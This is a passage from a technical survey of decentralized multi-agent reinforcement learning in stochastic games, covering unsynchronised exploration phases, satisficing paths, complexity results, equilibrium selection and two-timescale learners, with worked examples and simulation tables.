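The constant learning rate helps agents to forget outdated rewards. Suppose an agent has tried an action 100 times and earned 0.9 on average. Another agent then changes its policy, and the action's true value drops to 0.1. If the agent keeps a running average, which corresponds to a learning rate of 1/n, its estimate after m new samples is about

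(100 × 0.9 + m × 0.1) / (100 + m).

This falls below 0.5 only when m is greater than 100. With a constant rate of 0.08, each new sample removes 8 per cent of the remaining error, so the estimate is about 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.92ᵐ, which falls below 0.5 after 9 samples.

The difference grows with the amount of old data. The table also includes the 1/n^0.51 rate from Arslan and Yüksel's simulation. In the table, the estimate is 0.9 when the change happens.

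| Learning rate | New samples needed after 100 old ones | New samples needed after 10,000 old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 101 | 10,001 |
| 1/n^0.51 | 8 | 76 |
| 0.08 | 9 | 9 |

Even with longer phases, outdated rewards can dominate a running average. Suppose there are two agents and R = 3. One agent's phase may last 3T steps, and its partner may change policy T/2 steps before that phase ends. Outdated rewards then make up about five sixths of the running average, however large T is. With a constant learning rate, their weight shrinks exponentially as T grows.

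Yongacoglu and colleagues describe constant rates as critical for relaxing synchronisation. Their proof depends on them, but a rate such as 1/n^0.51 might also work. In a game with a single state, the weight of the outdated rewards in this example would still tend to zero as T grows, but more slowly.

With a constant rate, the estimates never settle exactly. A running average becomes steadily less noisy in an unchanging environment, but an estimate with α = 0.08 stays about as noisy as an average of 24 samples. If the action above earns either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.9, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Halving α reduces this to 0.04, but the agent then needs 17 samples instead of 9 to bring its estimate below 0.5 after the change. A small α therefore requires long phases.

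### Inertia and quiet stretches

In Young's process, inertia stops agents from always switching at the same moment. It also helps here because an agent that keeps its policy doesn't disturb what the others are learning. For games with a single state, Marden and colleagues had suggested informally that inertia might make synchronisation unnecessary, because all agents would sometimes happen to keep their policies long enough to correct their estimates.

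Yongacoglu and colleagues found two gaps in this argument. First, it didn't establish how quickly agents correct their estimates, which depends on the learning rate. Second, inertia makes agents less likely both to enter an equilibrium and to leave one, and the share of time they spend there depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

Their proof fills these gaps by dividing time into active periods and quiet stretches. An active period begins when some agent finishes a phase. It ends as soon as every agent has had at least one chance to revise its policy and none will have another for at least T/N steps, where N is the number of agents.

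For example, let T = 5,000, and suppose one agent's phases always last 5,000 steps and the other's 12,000. The first active period runs from step 5,000 to step 12,000, and the next from step 15,000 to step 25,000. Neither agent can change its policy between steps 12,000 and 15,000, or between steps 25,000 and 30,000.

The limits on phase lengths guarantee that every active period ends. Suppose that, after all agents had a chance to revise, each of the next N revision times came less than T/N steps after the one before. All N would fall within fewer than T steps of the revision that preceded them. No agent can revise twice in fewer than T steps, so each of the N agents would have to revise once, including the one that made that preceding revision. That agent would have finished a phase in fewer than T steps, which the algorithm doesn't allow.

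Quiet stretches therefore occur even without inertia. Inertia can prolong them, because agents may keep their policies throughout the next active period too. The longer quiet matters for agents that revise late in that period, because their estimates are reliable only if no agent has switched policies shortly before.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem applies to weakly acyclic games in which the agents can reach every state from every other state. The theorem doesn't list reachability as an assumption, but its proof uses it. The tolerances and experimentation rates must again be small enough for the game. The agents' random draws must be independent of one another and of the past.

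For any R and any δ > 0, the joint baseline policy is then an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ at every sufficiently late step, provided that the agents' learning rates are small enough and T is long enough given those rates and R.

With synchronised phases, Arslan and Yüksel could also prove almost sure convergence by making the phases progressively longer. The unsynchronised theorem doesn't include such a result because its phases never exceed RT steps and its learning rates stay constant, so errors can continue forever.

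The proof first shows that agents rarely leave an equilibrium. If they are at one when a quiet stretch begins, their estimates are probably accurate by the time it ends. The first agent to revise then finds that its policy is still a best reply and keeps it. The next agent's environment therefore stays the same, so it keeps its policy too, and so on through the active period. Each agent has at most R + 1 chances to revise in an active period, so an error could matter on at most (R + 1)N occasions. Small learning rates and a large T make an error on any of them unlikely.

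The agents' decisions to keep their policies depend on the rewards they received, so the proof can't treat their later data as independent of those decisions. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore consider the estimates that the agents would have formed from the same random draws if no agent had changed its policy since the last active period. These estimates are identical to the real ones until an agent changes its policy.

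One step of the proof needs a small repair. According to one lemma, an agent's estimates can come arbitrarily close to the Q-values against the other agents' baseline policies. This can't be right for a fixed experimentation rate, because the others' random actions shift the values it learns. But the theorem's threshold for ρ keeps this shift below half of η, the error allowance from the synchronised proof, so the other half can cover learning errors.

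The proof then shows that agents away from equilibrium have some chance of reaching one. They can follow a shortest path in the best-reply graph, with one arrow per active period. The agent whose turn it is switches once, and inertia keeps everyone else's policy unchanged. If L is the length of the longest of these shortest paths, the agents reach an equilibrium and hold it for a whole active period with probability at least (1 − θ)p, where θ is a small allowance for learning errors and

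p = ∏ⱼ min{(1 − λ)/Mⱼ, λ}^((R+1)(L+1)).

The product is over all agents, and Mⱼ is the number of deterministic policies of agent j. The exponent contains R + 1 because an agent may have to choose correctly at every chance it gets in an active period.

The rest follows from the same comparison of entry and exit probabilities as in the synchronised proof. Since p doesn't depend on the learning rates or on T, the agents' designer can fix λ and R first and then make errors as rare as p requires. In the conference version, *Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning in Stochastic Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel explain that they count agents as being at equilibrium only if they stay at the same equilibrium for a whole active period, because agents that arrive just before the period ends may still have estimates from an earlier joint policy.

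### The simulation

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a game with two agents, two states and two actions per agent. Rewards are higher in the good state than in the bad one, and in both states an agent gets the highest immediate reward when its action matches its partner's. The game stays in the good state with probability 0.5 whatever the agents do. It moves from the bad state to the good one with probability 0.9 if their actions differ and 0.25 if they match. With a discount factor of 0.8, leaving the bad state sooner is worth giving up some immediate reward, so at equilibrium the agents match in the good state and mismatch in the bad one.

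The agents can easily get caught in a cycle. If their actions match in the bad state, each agent has an incentive to change its action there, but if both do so, the actions match again.

Each agent drew its phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, so R = 3. The other settings were ρ = 0.05, λ = 0.2, ζ = 0.5 and α = 0.08. The 500 trials each started from random initial policies and ran for one million steps.

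| Step | Share of trials at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% |
| 20,000 | 72.8% |
| 30,000 | 97.4% |
| 40,000 | 98.4% |

The initial share was close to the 25 per cent expected by chance, as four of the 16 joint policies are equilibria. The share stabilised at more than 98 per cent after about 40,000 steps, when each agent had completed around four phases.

Imperfect estimates slowed the agents down. With the same inertia and distribution of phase lengths, agents that knew their exact best replies would have been at equilibrium in about 73.5 per cent of trials after 10,000 steps and 99 per cent after 20,000. The results don't separate the delay caused by outdated rewards from the delay caused by ordinary sampling noise.

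The agents did far better than the theorem guarantees. Any agent that isn't playing a best reply can create an equilibrium with a single switch, so L = 1. The formula then gives p = 0.2¹⁶, or about 7 × 10⁻¹². For the theorem to guarantee equilibrium 95 per cent of the time, the chance of an error within two active periods would have to be below about one in three trillion.

This test is fairly easy, however, because one correct switch is always enough. Yongacoglu and colleagues also didn't run the original algorithm with unsynchronised phases for comparison, so the simulation shows that constant learning rates can work, but not that decreasing ones would have failed.

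### What agents still have to coordinate

The agents no longer need a common schedule, but their phases must still be similar in length. If one agent used phases of 5,000 steps and the other used phases of 500,000, R would be 100, and p in the simulated game would fall to about 10⁻²⁸². The agents might still converge in practice, but the theorem would apply only if errors were that rare.

Agents also can't choose suitable settings entirely on their own. The minimum phase length depends on all agents' learning rates, and the limits on tolerance and experimentation depend on properties of the game that an independent learner can't observe. A designer can deal with this by choosing cautious values for all agents, but separate owners would have to agree on values or happen to choose suitable ones.

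Every agent must also run the same kind of algorithm. If one agent changed its policy every few steps, the quiet stretches would disappear and the others' estimates might never become reliable. Agents can draw their phase lengths at random, but the proof requires these lengths not to depend on what has happened in the game. An agent therefore can't end a phase early when its estimates settle, or extend one when its rewards suddenly change.

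Chasparis also criticised Marden and colleagues' algorithm because long phases make agents slow to react when the game changes, for example when rewards differ from one day to the next. Unsynchronised phases don't solve this problem. A constant learning rate lets an agent's estimates adapt quickly, but in the simulated setup the agent might still have to wait up to 15,000 steps before acting on them.

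## Can other update rules handle cycles or reach a better equilibrium?

An exploration phase only has to give every agent accurate estimates for the others' current policies. The learning part of the proof holds however the agents use those estimates afterwards, as long as they choose from a finite set of policies. A designer can therefore replace the best-reply rule at the end of each phase and keep the rest of the algorithm, as *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* does. Another rule may be useful because best replies can cycle forever in games that aren't weakly acyclic, and can settle at a bad equilibrium when a game has several.

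### Sets that best replies never leave

A cycling set is a group of joint policies that contains no equilibrium and that the agents cannot leave by playing best replies, whether they move alone or together. Young's process stays in any cycling set it enters. Since a finite game has finitely many deterministic joint policies, the process always ends at an equilibrium or in a cycling set.

A game can have both a cycle and an equilibrium. In Fabrikant and colleagues' extended version of matching pennies, each agent chooses H, T or X. The four cells without an X form a cycling set, and (X, X) is an equilibrium. In each of the other four cells, each agent has an incentive to switch. If only one switches, they are equally likely to land at the equilibrium or in the cycling set. If both switch, they land in another of these four cells. Agents who start in a random cell therefore reach the equilibrium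 with probability (1 + 4 × 1/2)/9 = 1/3. Otherwise they cycle forever and earn a combined 2 per step instead of 6.

Longer phases can't solve this problem. They make the agents follow Young's process more closely, including around the cycle.

### Letting dissatisfied agents search

Under a satisficing rule, an agent keeps its policy if that policy is a best reply. Otherwise, it may switch to any policy, even one that earns less. A satisficing path is a sequence of joint policies that follows this rule. Best-reply paths are a special case. Foster and Young's regret testing already relied on the satisficing idea.

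In the extended matching pennies game, suppose every dissatisfied agent draws one of its three actions at random. At (H, H), the row agent is satisfied and the column agent earns 0. If the column agent draws X, it still earns 0, but the row agent now earns 0 too, so it also becomes dissatisfied and draws at random. Both agents may then draw X and reach the equilibrium. From anywhere in the cycling set, reaching the equilibrium takes 24 updates on average, whereas agents using best replies would never reach it.

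The same method works in Shapley's game, where the only equilibrium is random. At row 1, column 2, the row agent is satisfied. If the column agent moves to column 1, both agents earn 0 and neither is playing a best reply. Both may then switch to the equilibrium, choosing each action with probability one third, which completes a satisficing path in two moves.

*Satisficing Paths* proves that every stochastic game with two agents has such a path to an ε-equilibrium, for any ε > 0, if agents may randomise and count as satisfied when they are within ε of a best reply. The only difficult case is when exactly one agent is satisfied. If the dissatisfied agent can change its policy so that both are dissatisfied, it does so, and then both can jump to an equilibrium. If it can't, it gradually shifts its policy towards a best reply. The other agent stays satisfied while the first is dissatisfied, and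 because values change continuously with the policies, it is still satisfied when the first agent comes within ε of a best reply, so the two are then at an ε-equilibrium.

The paper also covers symmetric stochastic games with any number of agents. In these games, all agents have the same actions and discount factor, and swapping two agents' actions swaps their rewards without affecting the next state. Agents with the same policy therefore earn the same, so either all of them are satisfied or none is. The proof builds a growing group of agents with one shared policy:

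- If the group is satisfied, a dissatisfied outsider copies its policy.
- If the group is dissatisfied, all its members copy some outsider.

Either the agents reach an ε-equilibrium along the way, or everyone ends up with the same unsatisfactory policy and can jump to one.

In this proof, every move before the final jump copies a policy that some agent already has, so the path can stay within any finite list of policies that all agents share, provided the list contains an ε-equilibrium. This is a practical advantage over the two-agent proof, which shifts a policy continuously and may leave the list. Independent learners need such a list because they can't search infinitely many randomised policies.

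### The algorithm for symmetric games

Each agent has the same finite list of randomised policies, all of which give every action a positive probability, so agents experiment simply by following their policies. The other agents' random actions don't distort an agent's estimates, because the agent needs to respond to how the others actually behave.

During a phase, the agent estimates its Q-function as before. It also estimates the value V of its current policy:

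V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + (1/m)[r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)],

where m counts its visits to s in that phase. At the end, the agent keeps its policy if

V̂(s) ≥ max_b Q̂(s, b) − ε − d

in every state, where d is a small allowance for errors in the estimates. Otherwise, it usually applies an update rule of the designer's choice, such as a small step towards a best reply, and sometimes draws a policy at random from the whole list. The random draws ensure that it can follow any satisficing path within the list.

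If the phases are long enough, d is small enough, and the agents can reach every state from every other, the probability that the joint policy is an ε-equilibrium is as close to 1 as desired at each sufficiently late update. The proof again compares the chances of entering and leaving equilibrium, but uses satisficing paths instead of best-reply paths.

The paper tests the algorithm on two agents in a game with two states, one a coordination game and the other a prisoner's dilemma. With γ = 0.8, each agent has about ten thousand policies, and each phase lasts 50,000 steps. The table shows how often the agents were at an ε-equilibrium in 250 runs. The last column is calculated for comparison, assuming that the first figure is the share of all joint policies that are ε-equilibria and that a referee redraws both policies at random after every phase until they form one.

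| Phase | Measured share at ε-equilibrium | Random search with a referee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 43.8% |
| 25 | 72.8% | 76.3% |
| 50 | 91.2% | 94.4% |

The agents did almost as well as the referee, although neither could tell whether the other was satisfied. But the task was fairly easy, because ε was 2, which let an agent lose up to almost a fifth of its best possible return in one of the states. With a smaller ε, far fewer joint policies would qualify.

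### Paths in games with any number of agents

In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) removed the symmetry requirement for single-state games by proving that every finite game of this kind has a satisficing path from any starting point to an exact equilibrium. With n agents, the path needs at most n moves.

Their proof works by increasing the number of dissatisfied agents. At each step, the dissatisfied agents change their strategies so that they all remain dissatisfied and at least one more agent becomes dissatisfied. If this continues until no agent is satisfied, all agents switch to an equilibrium together.

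The process may instead stop with some agents still satisfied, because the others can't make them dissatisfied while all remaining dissatisfied themselves. If the satisfied agents' strategies are held fixed, the remaining agents face a smaller game, which has its own equilibrium. The proof shows that they could get as close as they like to this equilibrium while all of them were still dissatisfied. The satisfied agents would stay satisfied throughout this approach and so, by continuity, at the equilibrium itself. The equilibrium of the smaller game is therefore an equilibrium of the whole game, and the dissatisfied agents can move straight to it.

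The proof that the agents can approach the equilibrium in this way requires each agent's expected reward to be linear in any one agent's probabilities when the others' are held fixed. Values in games with several states generally lack this property, so the question remains open for stochastic games with three or more agents. Yongacoglu and colleagues think the obstacle is their method of proof and that the result probably extends to these games. They also leave open whether the result holds when agents count as satisfied within some ε > 0 of a best response. This would increase the number of equilibria the agents could reach, but it would also make it harder to get satisfied agents to change their policies.

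Whether a satisficing path to equilibrium exists can depend on whether agents may randomise. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that when agents may use only deterministic actions, two agents can always find such a path if the game has a strict deterministic equilibrium, meaning one where each agent would lose by switching. This condition isn't enough for three agents, and they give a game with a single deterministic equilibrium that no satisficing path reaches if it starts from a joint action where exactly two agents are satisfied.

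### Why a short path can be hard to find

*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* describes its result as a proof of existence, because an analyst who knows the whole game chooses each move. A two-move path is of little use to agents who search blindly if the second move must land on one particular joint policy among a hundred million.

No update rule is likely to find equilibria quickly in all stochastic games. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This means that an efficient method for finding one would also give an efficient method for every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general algorithm.

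The result concerns stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. It holds for two agents who take turns, with γ = 1/2 and some fixed ε that doesn't shrink as the game grows. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from a long horizon or a demand for high precision.

The proof turns a type of circuit into a game. In each state, one agent chooses between two actions, and the probability of the second action represents a number in the circuit. Small groups of states act as gates, with rewards and transitions chosen so that these probabilities approximately satisfy the gates' equations at an approximate equilibrium. Finding such an equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as solving the circuit, which is PPAD-hard.

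PPAD-hardness also limits learning algorithms, because someone who knows the game could simulate the learners and read off their final policies. *Satisficing Paths* argues that this doesn't conflict with its theorem, since its algorithm is randomised and it makes no claim about speed. The second reason resolves the conflict, because randomness alone probably wouldn't make PPAD-hard problems easy.

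Settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium makes the problem no easier when agents take turns, because only one agent acts in each state and there is nothing to correlate. In matrix games, by contrast, such an equilibrium is easy to compute. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends this hardness result for turn-taking agents to games where both agents affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions.

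Those results require the policy to satisfy the equilibrium condition from every state. If the condition only has to hold on average over the starting states, researchers have proved hardness for a fixed ε only under a further conjecture, "PCP for PPAD". Without that conjecture, they have proved hardness for an ε that shrinks as the number of states grows.

The second relaxation lets policies also depend on the number of steps so far, which helps when combined with the first. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind, but the agents need a shared source of random numbers. The number of games it must play grows with the cube of the number of states and with the largest number of actions any single agent has, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points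 out that other efficient methods, such as V-learning, produce policies that depend on the history of play.

These hardness results concern stochastic games in general. They don't rule out fast learning in special classes such as teams.

### Settling at a poor equilibrium

Even in a team, best replies may end at a poor equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier's matching game can be changed so that both agents earn 10 if they match on action 1, 1 if they match on action 2, and 0 otherwise. Best replies then never leave the equilibrium where both play action 2, although both agents could earn ten times as much. They would still not leave it if matching on action 2 earned each agent only 0.001.

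Altabaa and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of ending at each equilibrium. They assume exact best replies, so the joint policy follows a Markov chain that stops moving once it reaches an equilibrium. Let the matrix W contain the probabilities of moving between joint policies outside equilibrium in one update, and let Z contain the probabilities of moving from each of these to each equilibrium. By the standard result for such chains, the probabilities of ending at each equilibrium are the entries of

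(I − W)⁻¹Z,

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the first agent starts with action 1 and has inertia 0.9, while the second starts with action 2 and has inertia 0.5. The formula gives a probability of 5/6 that both end up on action 1, because the second agent is likely to switch first. If they swap starting actions, that probability is 1/6. The rewards of 10 and 1 determine which replies are best, but they don't enter the formula, so they don't make the better equilibrium more likely.

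### Remembering better results

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* modifies decentralized Q-learning so that agents in a team reach the best joint policy. Each agent scores its overall performance and uses a fixed number of recent scores to estimate the highest score it could achieve, which becomes its aspiration level. An agent that falls short of this level searches for another policy, even if its current one is a best reply.

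In the modified matching game, an agent that remembers earning 10 won't be satisfied with 1. But if all its remembered scores are 1, it has no evidence that anything better exists, so the method also needs random search.

The paper proves that agents in common interest games converge to the best joint policies with high probability. These games include teams and all other games in which every agent strictly prefers the same set of joint policies to the rest. This matters because each agent can then recognise the best outcome from its own score. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each agent scores highest when it alone defects, so the two agents can't both get their highest scores at once.

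A version for weakly acyclic games reaches an equilibrium, and the best one if the game is also a common interest game. Another version uses aspiration levels that the designer sets in advance, and converges almost surely. But the designer must know a level that separates the best joint policies from all others. In the matching game, any level between 1 and 10 works.

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) takes rules for choosing among equilibria in single-state games and applies them separately in each state of a game with a fixed number of steps, using learned Q-values as the rewards. One such rule is log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule. In a potential game, the share of time that agents spend at joint policies with the highest potential tends to 1 as the temperature τ falls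 to 0.

Lowering the temperature improves the eventual outcome but can greatly delay it. Suppose the two ways of matching earn 10 and 9. At τ = 1, the agents spend 73 per cent of their time at the better equilibrium in the long run, and leave the worse one about once in 8,000 updates. At τ = 0.2, the share rises to 99 per cent, but they leave the worse one only about once in 3.5 × 10¹⁹ updates. Zhang and colleagues also define their Q-values for joint actions, which independent learners don't observe.

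### Choosing an equilibrium with one bit

In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, each agent observes the state, its own actions and its own rewards. While exploring, it also sends all the other agents a single bit per round, meaning "content" or "discontent".

The agents try deterministic joint policies uniformly at random. An agent always signals that it is discontent if its policy falls short of a best reply by more than its tolerance. Otherwise, it signals that it is content with a probability that rises with its own expected discounted reward U. If the aim is to maximise the sum of all agents' rewards, this probability is ξ^(C − U), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and C is at least as large as any possible U.

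If all agents are within their tolerances, the probability that they all signal content is the product of their individual probabilities. Multiplying these adds the exponents, so the result depends on the sum of the agents' rewards, although no agent knows that sum. In the modified matching game with ξ = 0.9 and C = 10, both agents always signal content when both play action 1. When both play action 2, each signals content with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so both do with probability 0.15. If their actions don't match, neither signals content. Both playing action 1 therefore accounts for 87 per cent of the rounds in which both are content.

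In the simpler of the paper's two algorithms, the agents explore for a while and then commit to the joint policy they unanimously approved most often. Each agent only has to remember its own part of that policy. The paper proves that under mild conditions, the expected total shortfall in welfare relative to always playing the best equilibrium grows at most logarithmically with time, apart from approximation errors.

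This applies to general finite stochastic games, as long as the tolerances are large enough for some deterministic joint policy to satisfy every agent. But uniform exploration is slow, because even two agents with two actions in each of ten states have more than a million deterministic joint policies to try. The agents must also signal honestly, because an agent that prefers one equilibrium could signal discontent at all the others until the group commits to it.

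### How the speed of revision changes the outcome

In Martucci and colleagues' soft decentralized expected SARSA, agents receive no signals beyond what independent learners normally observe. When they revise their behaviour after a phase, they move the Q-values that guide their actions only part of the way towards the new estimates. These partial updates don't change which joint policies are equilibria, but they can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

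Martucci and colleagues study this in a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier. When the game has two equilibria, the agents always defect in one and cooperate only after joint cooperation in the other. If agents switch to best replies at once, a random start leads to the cooperative equilibrium with probability 1/4, whatever their inertia.

If one agent always defects and the other cooperates conditionally, the outcome again depends on who switches first. With very small steps and almost no inertia, an agent switches when its Q-values cross. Let x be how much its Q-values initially favour its current action after joint cooperation, and m how much its new estimates favour the other action. The time until the Q-values cross is proportional to log(1 + x/m), so an agent with more to gain from switching tends to switch sooner.

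Two examples, ignoring random actions, show that small steps can favour either equilibrium. A lone defector earns 1 and its partner 0 in both.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joint cooperation | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Reward for joint defection | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Defector's gain from switching | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Conditional cooperator's gain from switching | 0.2 | 0.5 |
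| Probability of reaching cooperation | 0.98 | 0.10 |

With immediate switching, the last row would be 0.5 in both cases. These probabilities follow Martucci and colleagues' formula, which treats the initial preferences x as uniformly distributed. The algorithm specifies that agents draw their initial Q-values uniformly instead, which makes large differences between two values less common than small ones. Under that assumption, the probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.13.

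The paper proves that, from a random start, the probability of reaching conditional cooperation lies between 1/16 and 3/4 for every step size and inertia, as long as both equilibria exist. In one setting of its simulations, which had 2,000 runs per setting, very small steps raised the probability from 25 per cent to about 60 per cent. Because the simulations used exact Q-values, they don't show how estimation errors from phases of limited length would affect these figures.

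The paper's introduction also mentions a range of settings in which only cooperation is an equilibrium, but its proposition contradicts this. Always defecting is an equilibrium at every discount factor and experimentation rate, because a partner who always defects ignores the state, so the other agent gains nothing by cooperating.

Martucci and colleagues draw a parallel with pricing programs, which can keep prices high by punishing any firm that undercuts the others. Programmers often choose small update steps to make learning more stable. If the same mechanism operates in pricing, small steps could make collusion more or less likely, depending on how much each switch would increase the programs' payoffs.

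## Can independent learners converge without exploration phases?

Some independent learners provably converge without exploration phases, which give each agent time to learn while the others' policies stay fixed. These learners change their policies at every step, so their algorithms keep the environment predictable in other ways, for example by slowing down one part of the learning, taking very small steps or adding a lot of randomness. Most of these methods either work only in special classes of games or converge to something weaker than an equilibrium.

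### Learning at two speeds

*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies two-agent zero-sum stochastic games. Many of these games, like matching pennies, have no deterministic equilibrium, so Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm can't converge in them. The agents know how large rewards can be, but not that the game is zero-sum.

An agent keeps an estimate q̂(s, a) for each action in each state and a separate estimate v̂(s) of what the state itself is worth. In state s, it picks action a by the Boltzmann rule, with probability π(a | s). After receiving reward r and reaching s′, it updates

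q̂(s, a) ← q̂(s, a) + (α/π(a | s)) [ r + γ v̂(s′) − q̂(s, a) ],

v̂(s) ← v̂(s) + β [ Σ_b π(b | s) q̂(s, b) − v̂(s) ].

The first update uses v̂(s′) where ordinary Q-learning uses max_b q̂(s′, b). Dividing α by π(a | s) gives rare actions larger steps (capped at 1), so the estimates for all actions move equally fast on average.

Both learning rates fall as the agent revisits the state, but β falls faster. For example, if α = c^−0.6 and β = 1/c at the c-th visit, β is 2.5 per cent of α after 10,000 visits and 0.4 per cent after a million. The agents' state values therefore change much more slowly than their action estimates and policies.

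To see why this helps, suppose v̂ didn't change at all. A joint action a in state s would then always be worth

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v̂(s′)

to an agent, where the sum runs over the next states s′. Whenever the agents returned to s, they would be playing the same matrix game, called the stage game. Each agent would still face an opponent that was learning, but Leslie and Collins had already shown that individual Q-learners converge in zero-sum matrix games. In ordinary Q-learning, the stage game's payoffs change as quickly as the policies do, so that result doesn't apply.

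As the agents approach a smoothed equilibrium of the stage game at each state s, v̂(s) drifts towards that game's value. This is a noisy version of Shapley's method for solving zero-sum stochastic games, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the value of its stage game. Like the Bellman update, this replacement is a contraction, so repeating it leads to the correct values.

The proof must account for each agent having its own v̂. If one agent values a state at 3 and its opponent values it at 1, both want to go there, and the stage game they perceive isn't zero-sum. Sayin and colleagues show that these disagreements fade. They also restrict the learning rates so that the fast estimates in a rarely visited state don't fall too far behind the slow estimates elsewhere.

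They prove almost sure convergence in two versions:

- If some sequence of joint actions leads from every state to every other, the agents can lower the temperature to a small positive level τ. Their value estimates then end up within a fixed multiple of τ of the equilibrium values.
- If the agents keep reaching every state whatever they do, they can lower the temperature to 0, and their value estimates converge to the exact equilibrium values.

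In both versions, the policies that approach equilibrium are weighted averages of the agents' past policies. The theorem doesn't show that the current policies converge.

The first version gives much tighter limits when agents are less patient. In a simulated game with five states, three actions, γ = 0.6 and rewards of at most 1, Sayin and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.0002. At that temperature, their formulas guarantee values within about 0.007 of equilibrium and average policies that no agent could improve on by more than about 0.05. At γ = 0.9, these limits would be about 0.09 and 3.5.

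The second version requires extremely slow cooling. The simulation started at a temperature of 0.07. Under the published formula, the temperature would still be 0.066 after a million visits to a state, and it would take about 10⁹⁸ visits to halve. The value estimates approached the equilibrium values, but the experiment effectively tested a small constant temperature.

Ozdaglar and colleagues describe related learners for agents with more information. In one version the agents know the game and observe the opponent's actions, and in another they observe those actions but don't know the game.

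Neither version of the theorem establishes how long learning takes. Chen and colleagues proved finite-time bounds for related learners in zero-sum games in 2023, according to *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026). Those learners update their state values only at the end of an inner loop. The loop resembles an exploration phase, except that the values stay fixed while the policies change.

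### A third speed for policies

In the actor-dual-critic method of Donmez and colleagues, each agent also stores its policy, called the actor, and updates it at a speed between those of its two critics. The fast critic estimates q̂ and the slow critic estimates v̂, much as before. The actor moves in small steps towards the action with the highest q̂, while keeping a probability ρ of choosing at random.

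The stored policy is therefore a running average of past best replies. In matching pennies, an agent's best reply may keep switching between heads and tails while the average settles near an even mix of the two. Since the agents play these averages, the theorem applies to their current policies.

Donmez and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agents approach an approximate equilibrium in two-agent zero-sum games and in teams of any size. In the long run, no agent can gain more than

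2ρr_max/(1 − γ)²

by changing its policy, where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, this limit is 20. It tells us nothing, because all values lie between −10 and 10 anyway. To bring the limit down to 1, ρ has to be 0.005.

Convergence in teams needs a different proof because teams can have several equilibria with different values, and Shapley's contraction argument no longer works. Donmez and colleagues show that the estimated values eventually stop falling, apart from vanishingly small drops. Since the values are bounded, they must converge. The learners may still reach a poor equilibrium. For zero-sum games, the paper only sketches the proof, which closely follows earlier work.

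The theorem requires every joint action to have some chance of leading from any state to any other in a single step. The repeated prisoner's dilemma meets this condition if its state is sometimes wrong. Gao and colleagues' grid doesn't, because agents can move only one cell at a time.

The three speeds also separate slowly. For teams, the conditions on the learning rates mean that the actor's rate is still less than four times the slow critic's after a million steps. Convergence in the limit therefore doesn't imply that the speeds separate enough in a run of practical length.

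### Small steps in potential games

In a policy gradient method, an agent calculates how small changes to its action probabilities would affect its expected reward, then adjusts the probabilities to raise that reward. Leonardos and colleagues prove that independent agents using this method converge to equilibrium in Markov potential games.

When one agent changes its policy, the potential Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's expected return, so each agent's gradient is its own part of the gradient of Φ. When all agents take a gradient step at once, they are therefore doing gradient ascent on Φ, even though none of them computes it. Φ keeps rising if the steps are small enough. Where the agents stop, none can improve its return through a small change to its own policy. If the agents also keep visiting every state, each is then playing a best response to the others.

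The matching game shows how this works. If the agents choose action 1 with probabilities p and q, each expects to earn

10[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

The slope is 10(2q − 1) for the first agent and 10(2p − 1) for the second. Suppose p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and each agent's step is 0.01 times its slope. The first step takes them to p = 0.84 and q = 0.28. The first agent initially favored its action more strongly, so the second agent switches, and after 13 steps both always choose action 1.

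Two agents who start fully mismatched swap actions forever if their steps are ten times as large, just as they would if both played best replies simultaneously. From the same start, the smaller steps with exact slopes lead them to p = q = 1/2, an equilibrium where each earns only 5. Any small disturbance that favours one action overall would move them away from it.

Independent learners have to estimate the slopes from their rewards. A standard method is to play through a run of the game and credit each action with the rewards that followed it. The agents keep their policies fixed during the run, so some versions still have short phases.

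Outside potential games, the agents may have no common function to increase. In matching pennies, simultaneous steps of a fixed size make them spiral away from the equilibrium. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) avoid this in zero-sum games by having one agent learn more slowly than its opponent. Sayin and colleagues object that the agents must then somehow agree on who learns slowly.

### V-learning and correlated equilibria

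V-learning applies to general games with a fixed number of steps. Each agent keeps a value for every state at every step and uses a bandit algorithm to choose its actions there. This ensures that the agent does almost as well on average as it would have with any one fixed action, even if the rewards keep changing. The other agents can therefore change their policies at any time.

The target is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, define it for joint policies that depend only on the current state. Such a policy π gives the odds of each joint action in each state, so the agents' choices may be correlated. It is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if

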